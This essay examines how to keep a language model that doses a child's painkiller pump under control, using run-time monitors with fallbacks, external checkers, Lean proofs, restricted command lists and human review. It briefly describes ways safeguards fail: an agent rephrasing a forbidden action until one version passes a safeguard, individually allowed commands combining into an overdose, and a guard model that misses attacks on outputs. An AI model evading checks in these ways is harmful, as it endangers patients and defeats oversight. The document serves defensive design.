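The program stops the extra zero whether it came from a hallucination, a random draw or a rounding error, so nobody has to predict when the model will fail. But the limits only cap the size of an error. A permitted dose can still be dangerous for a child who shouldn't be getting the drug at all, and in the fourth and fifth rows the true dose is above the limit the program is supposed to enforce.

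The hospital also has to make sure the check is running. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, tested NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source software for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. If a developer turned on the fact-checking setting but didn't enable the check itself, the software gave no error, and contradictory statements passed in all 30 runs.

### A monitor with a fallback

A limit on each command ignores the drug already in the child's body. Run-time assurance adds a monitor that tracks the state of the system, and a simple controller that can take over. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. On the pump it could work like this:

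1. Every half hour, the model proposes a rate.
2. The monitor, a small program that engineers can verify, calculates how much of the drug the child would have in her body half an hour later.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep her safe from that point, the pump follows the proposal.
4. If not, the fallback takes over. In this case it stops the pump and calls a nurse.

Suppose the body clears half of the drug every two hours, the ceiling is 80 micrograms per kilogram in the body, and the girl has 75. After half an hour, 63 will be left. A rate of 40 micrograms per kilogram per hour would add about 18 in that time, bringing the total to 81, so the monitor rejects it even though 40 is within the permitted range. A rate of 25 would bring the total to about 75, so the monitor accepts it.

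If the monitor's calculation is right and the fallback works, the amount in her body never exceeds 80, whatever the model proposes. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them, but they don't have to show that the model almost never fails. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, describes how to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions in this way. American F-16 fighters have carried a similar system since 2014, with a human pilot in the model's place. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls it upright and makes it climb.

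The model's quality still matters, because every takeover is a chance for the fallback to fail. If the model causes one takeover per 100 hours and the fallback fails once in 10,000 takeovers, the whole system fails about once in a million hours. That rate is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system. An unreliable model would also keep stopping the pump, which would leave the child in pain.

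### Propose, test and try again

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model suggest plans, which external checkers called critics then test. Hard critics test whether a plan works, and soft critics assess matters such as style. The program sends any criticism back to the model, which tries again until a plan passes the critics' tests or the attempts run out.

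When the girl recovers, her doctor wants to lower the rate from 25 to 5 micrograms per kilogram per hour before stopping the drug, with no cut larger than 20%. The model proposes 25, 20, 15, 10, 5. The checker rejects this schedule because going from 20 to 15 is a 25% cut. Given this feedback, the model might replace 15 with 16 and continue in smaller steps. If the checker is sound, any schedule it passes must obey the rule. Stechly and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a sound checker in this way.

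A checker can reject a bad schedule without showing whether a good one exists. Getting from 25 to 5 takes at least eight cuts, which would be impossible within a day if the ward allowed only one cut every four hours. The model could then go on proposing schedules forever, and the checker would reject each one. A planning program that searched all the possibilities would find that no schedule works.

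As with self-checking, more attempts give a wrong answer more chances to pass. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent can keep rephrasing a forbidden action until one version gets past a safeguard. The hospital should therefore limit the number of attempts and call a person when the limit is reached.

Who writes the tests also matters. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) had one model, the planner, divide a task into parts and write tests for each part, while a cheaper model did the work. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, as the planner.

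| Method | Hard programming tasks | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone, with tools | 36.5 | 40.8 |
| Planner and cheaper model, no checks | 28.4 | 21.4 |
| Same, with a general check by a language model | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| Same, with tests written for each part | 40.5 | 41.2 |

The specific tests helped much more than the general check, but on the maths problems the whole system was barely better than GPT-4.1 alone. The benefit also varied between models. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, the system solved 89% of an easier set of programming tasks, compared with 95% for o3 alone.

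These tests still depend on how the planner interprets the task, so the hospital should write the safety tests itself. If the planner interprets "no cut larger than 20%" as 20% of the starting rate, its test will allow every cut of 5 and pass the schedule that the hospital's own checker rejected.

Even a good checker can receive the wrong problem. Yin built a maths system around a checker that passed all 42 of its own tests. The system solved 16, 15 and 13 out of 20 problems in three runs, while the same model without the system solved all 20 each time. Yin attributes the results mainly to how the model split up the problems before they reached the checker.

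### What a proof checker cannot tell

The strictest kind of test is a computer-checked proof, such as one written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), many of them have Lean versions, and OpenAI says that some of the others could have issues. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

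OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, so formal proofs protect against this kind of mistake.

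But as Yin points out, a proof checker can't check whether somebody has proved the right statement. A flawless proof might show that the pump's program never allows a rate above 40 times the child's weight. If the program receives the weight in pounds, the girl's 12 kilograms become 26.5, and the limit rises from 480 to about 1,060 micrograms an hour. The proof is still valid because it doesn't specify the unit of weight.

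A Lean proof can also differ from the argument that people read. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean may therefore not have checked the argument in the paper.

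People therefore need to compare the two versions, especially when one model wrote both. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the same model found the arguments and translated them into Lean. A hospital would likewise have to confirm that a proof is about the program installed on its pumps.

Checking a model's proposed answers also doesn't reveal the ones it left out. In one of Yin's tests, the answers to a problem were 0 and 2, but the system gave only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked but didn't reveal the missing 0. Similarly, the hospital can test that its pump handles every listed hazard without learning whether the list is complete.

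Yin argues that no checker can fully close this gap for open-ended questions such as diagnosis, though a fixed rule can be reliable within a narrow area. One of Yin's tests used the Alvarado score, which rates the likelihood of appendicitis from eight findings. When some findings were missing, the program calculated the range of possible scores. In one case the range was 3 to 8, too wide to support the model's confident diagnosis. The pump could treat a missing weight the same way. If the girl's age suggests that she weighs between 10 and 14 kilograms, it should apply the upper limit for 10 kilograms, which is 400 micrograms an hour.

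### Using the model only before deployment

The hospital could also keep the model out of the running system altogether:

1. Engineers write the requirements and tests for a dosing program.
2. The model writes the program.
3. Engineers read it, test it and prove what they can about it.
4. They freeze the approved version, and the pump refuses to run any other.
5. The pump runs the program without the model.

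When a model is used to write a program that is reviewed before use, the model's randomness is harmless and even useful, since engineers can ask for ten versions and keep the best. The finished program is ordinary software, so tracing and structural coverage are useful again. Its safety depends on how many of the model's mistakes get past the review, rather than how often the model makes them.

Some mistakes will survive weak tests. Yin notes that most problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks, have only three to five tests each, so a wrong program can pass. For example, some databases record a missing weight as 999. A program that sets an hourly limit by multiplying weight by 40 would then allow almost 40,000 micrograms an hour, and tests with weights of 12 and 30 kilograms wouldn't reveal the problem.

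Review also takes much longer than generation. OpenAI's mathematicians and outside readers now face hundreds of manuscripts at once, and a hospital whose model produced a new dosing program every day would soon have a similar backlog. The hospital would also have to repeat the review whenever the requirements changed, such as when a supplier changed the drug's strength.

A frozen program also loses much of what makes a language model attractive. It can use the girl's weight and pain score, but not a note saying she is hard to wake, unless the engineers made that an input. As a compromise, the model can write a schedule for one child, which a program checks and a doctor signs before the pump starts. The pump then needs a rule for abandoning the schedule, such as stopping if the child's breathing slows.

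### A short list of commands

If the hospital wants the model to respond to changes as they happen, it can restrict the model's output to a fixed list of commands. The list might contain only "keep the rate", "raise it by 10%", "lower it by 10%", "pause" and "call a nurse". As the model generates its answer, the program sets the probability of every token that can't continue one of these commands to zero and rescales the rest.

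This approach cannot produce a rate of 3,000, and engineers can test each command in a wide range of situations. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) gives a fuller example, in which an agent looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent can read sensor data and run a simulation. If the simulated risk is high enough, it can also reduce the vehicle's power, because that command is reversible and capped. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person. Nowaczyk argues for this design but doesn't measure how well it works.

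Like top-k and top-p sampling, a restricted list of replies can exclude the best one, such as a question about the girl's breathing. The "Call a nurse" option lets the model refer the case to a person, but the model may not select it.

Commands that are safe individually can also cause harm together. Five increases of 10% take a rate of 25 micrograms per kilogram to 40.3, which is above the limit. Bellay and colleagues call such sequences mosaic actions. The program has to check the total effect as well as each step. It should also give each command a unique number, so that if a network fault sends "raise it by 10%" twice, the rate rises only once.

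The model may also misunderstand what a command does. Bellay and colleagues imagine a command labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. A more likely case on a ward is a "resume" command that restarts the pump at the previous patient's rate. The agent would choose a permitted command for a sensible reason and still give the wrong dose.

None of these restrictions ensures that the command goes to the right child. A wristband scan would catch a mix-up between two pumps, because it gets the child's identity from a separate source. The scan wouldn't help if the laboratory had filed another child's results in the girl's record. A doctor's approval also gives limited protection because, as Yin explains, it records only that somebody authorised an action, not that the action was correct or that the pump carried it out.

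### Where the constraints come from

All four designs need somebody to write down what is safe, and a dose per kilogram is an easy case. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose specifying this with operations research, the branch of applied mathematics used to plan things such as flight schedules, stock levels and power supply. They argue that the more freedom an agent has, the more explicit its constraints need to be.

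One approach separates semantic constraints, which concern the content of an output, from structural ones, which an action must satisfy to be feasible. For instance, a ward can't run more pumps than it has, and the amount of drug that leaves a syringe must equal the amount delivered. Instructions in a prompt can describe such constraints but can't enforce them. The model therefore proposes an action, and an optimisation program checks it and, if it isn't allowed, changes it to one that is.

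For doses, rejecting a value outside the permitted range is safer than repairing it. If the program changed 3,000 to the nearest permitted rate, the girl would get 480 micrograms an hour, 60% more than she needs, and the nurse might never learn of the error. Dai and colleagues reduce this danger by logging every repair and treating repeated repairs as a warning.

They also want designers to choose rules for the worst plausible conditions instead of the average. In symbols, the designer looks for

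min over θ of max over P of E[C(θ, x)],

where θ is the rule, P is the mix of cases the system might meet, x is a case drawn from that mix, and C is the harm done. Take two dosing rules. Rule A harms 1 in 10,000 ordinary patients but 1 in 100 of those with failing kidneys. Rule B harms 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The table shows the number of patients harmed in 100,000 infusions.

| Share of patients with failing kidneys | Rule A | Rule B |
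|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, as now | 15 | 20 |
| 10%, if the ward begins to take kidney patients | 109 | 28 |

Rule A is better today, but rule B is much better in the worst case. The result depends on somebody deciding that 10% is plausible. If the designers never think of kidney patients, their calculation will rank rule A higher.

*Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual paper and reports no trial of the whole design. The closest evidence it cites is a laboratory study in which generative agents ran a simulated supply chain at a lower total cost than human teams. These savings depended on constraints such as budget caps, which prevented panic ordering. Dai and colleagues favour generators that confine randomness to the starting point, though they warn that a deterministic system with the wrong constraints can spread a mistake faster.

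### Checkers that share the fault

When the girl's weight is wrongly recorded as 21 kilograms, the model and the monitor both use the wrong weight. The monitor's arithmetic is correct, but it still passes a dose above the limit. Scales built into the bed would expose the error because they don't depend on the record.

Vehicles have the same problem. Dai and colleagues mention a Waymo recall in December 2025 over software that could let cars pass stopped school buses. A hard rule against passing a stopped school bus only works if the car detects the bus and that it has stopped. If the monitor relies on the same cameras and neural network as the controller, it can make the same detection error and let the car pass, even if it applies the rule correctly to the information it receives.

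A second language model is often not independent enough to check the first, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Dai and colleagues add that a second model doesn't encode the hospital's constraints, and they call "AI checks AI" a weak safeguard.

In Yin's tests of NeMo Guardrails, the guard was a language model from the same family as the one it protected. It blocked two kinds of attack in every run when it screened inputs, but let both through in every run when it screened outputs. The tests were small and artificial, but good results on inputs would have been a poor guide to the rest of the system.

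### When stopping is not safe

The pump has an easy fallback, which is to stop, because a child can go without this painkiller for a short time. Other drugs keep a patient's blood pressure from collapsing, and stopping one of those could kill the patient within minutes. For these drugs, the fallback would have to keep the last rate a doctor approved and sound an alarm, which is safe only until the patient's condition changes. An aircraft in flight has even fewer options because its fallback has to be able to fly and land the aircraft.

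As the fallback's job gets harder, the fallback becomes more like the complex controller it is supposed to replace, and harder to verify. Sometimes even the best available fallback does harm. Dai and colleagues describe how power grid operators plan for the loss of one component and then of a second, and in an extreme case deliberately cut off some customers to prevent a wider collapse.

A fallback also has to start in time, so a proof that it works is of little use if the run-time monitor doesn't detect that it is needed. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, under which developers define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them, and then switch to safe behaviour. But they found that developers have made only limited progress in combining formal verification with run-time monitoring across power systems, vehicles and robots, computing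 centres, and communication networks.

### People who approve too quickly

Most of these designs call in a person as the last step, but that person may simply accept the model's proposal, the automation bias that Cummings warns about. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that occasionally failed to point out an event. Students with the aid missed more of those events than students without it.

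Reviewers can also miss an answer that sounds confident but lacks evidence. In a small test on fictional medical cases, Yin used a simple rule to flag diagnoses a model had made without enough laboratory data. The rule flagged three, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. Yin judged the cases without independent confirmation, so this only illustrates what a rule can add.

Reviewers can approve proposals without checking them. If a nurse catches 90% of wrong rates when she works out the dose herself, but does so for only one proposal in five and approves the rest on trust, she catches 18% of all wrong rates. More alarms would probably make this worse, because reviewers would have less time for each one. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend setting alarm thresholds that account for reviewers' workload as well as missed dangers, false alarms and delays.

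Bellay and colleagues contrast blaming a person for an error with changing the system around that person. Telling the nurse to be more careful takes the first approach. Under the second, the hospital could hide the model's rate until she has entered her own, then have a program compare the two. This takes longer, but it gives the hospital a second judgement that the model hasn't influenced.

The hospital could also measure how well its staff spot wrong proposals. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine, and record how many they spot. Similarly, the hospital could mix wrong proposals for invented patients into a training session. If the nurses caught only 18% of them, the hospital would know not to count their approval as a safeguard.
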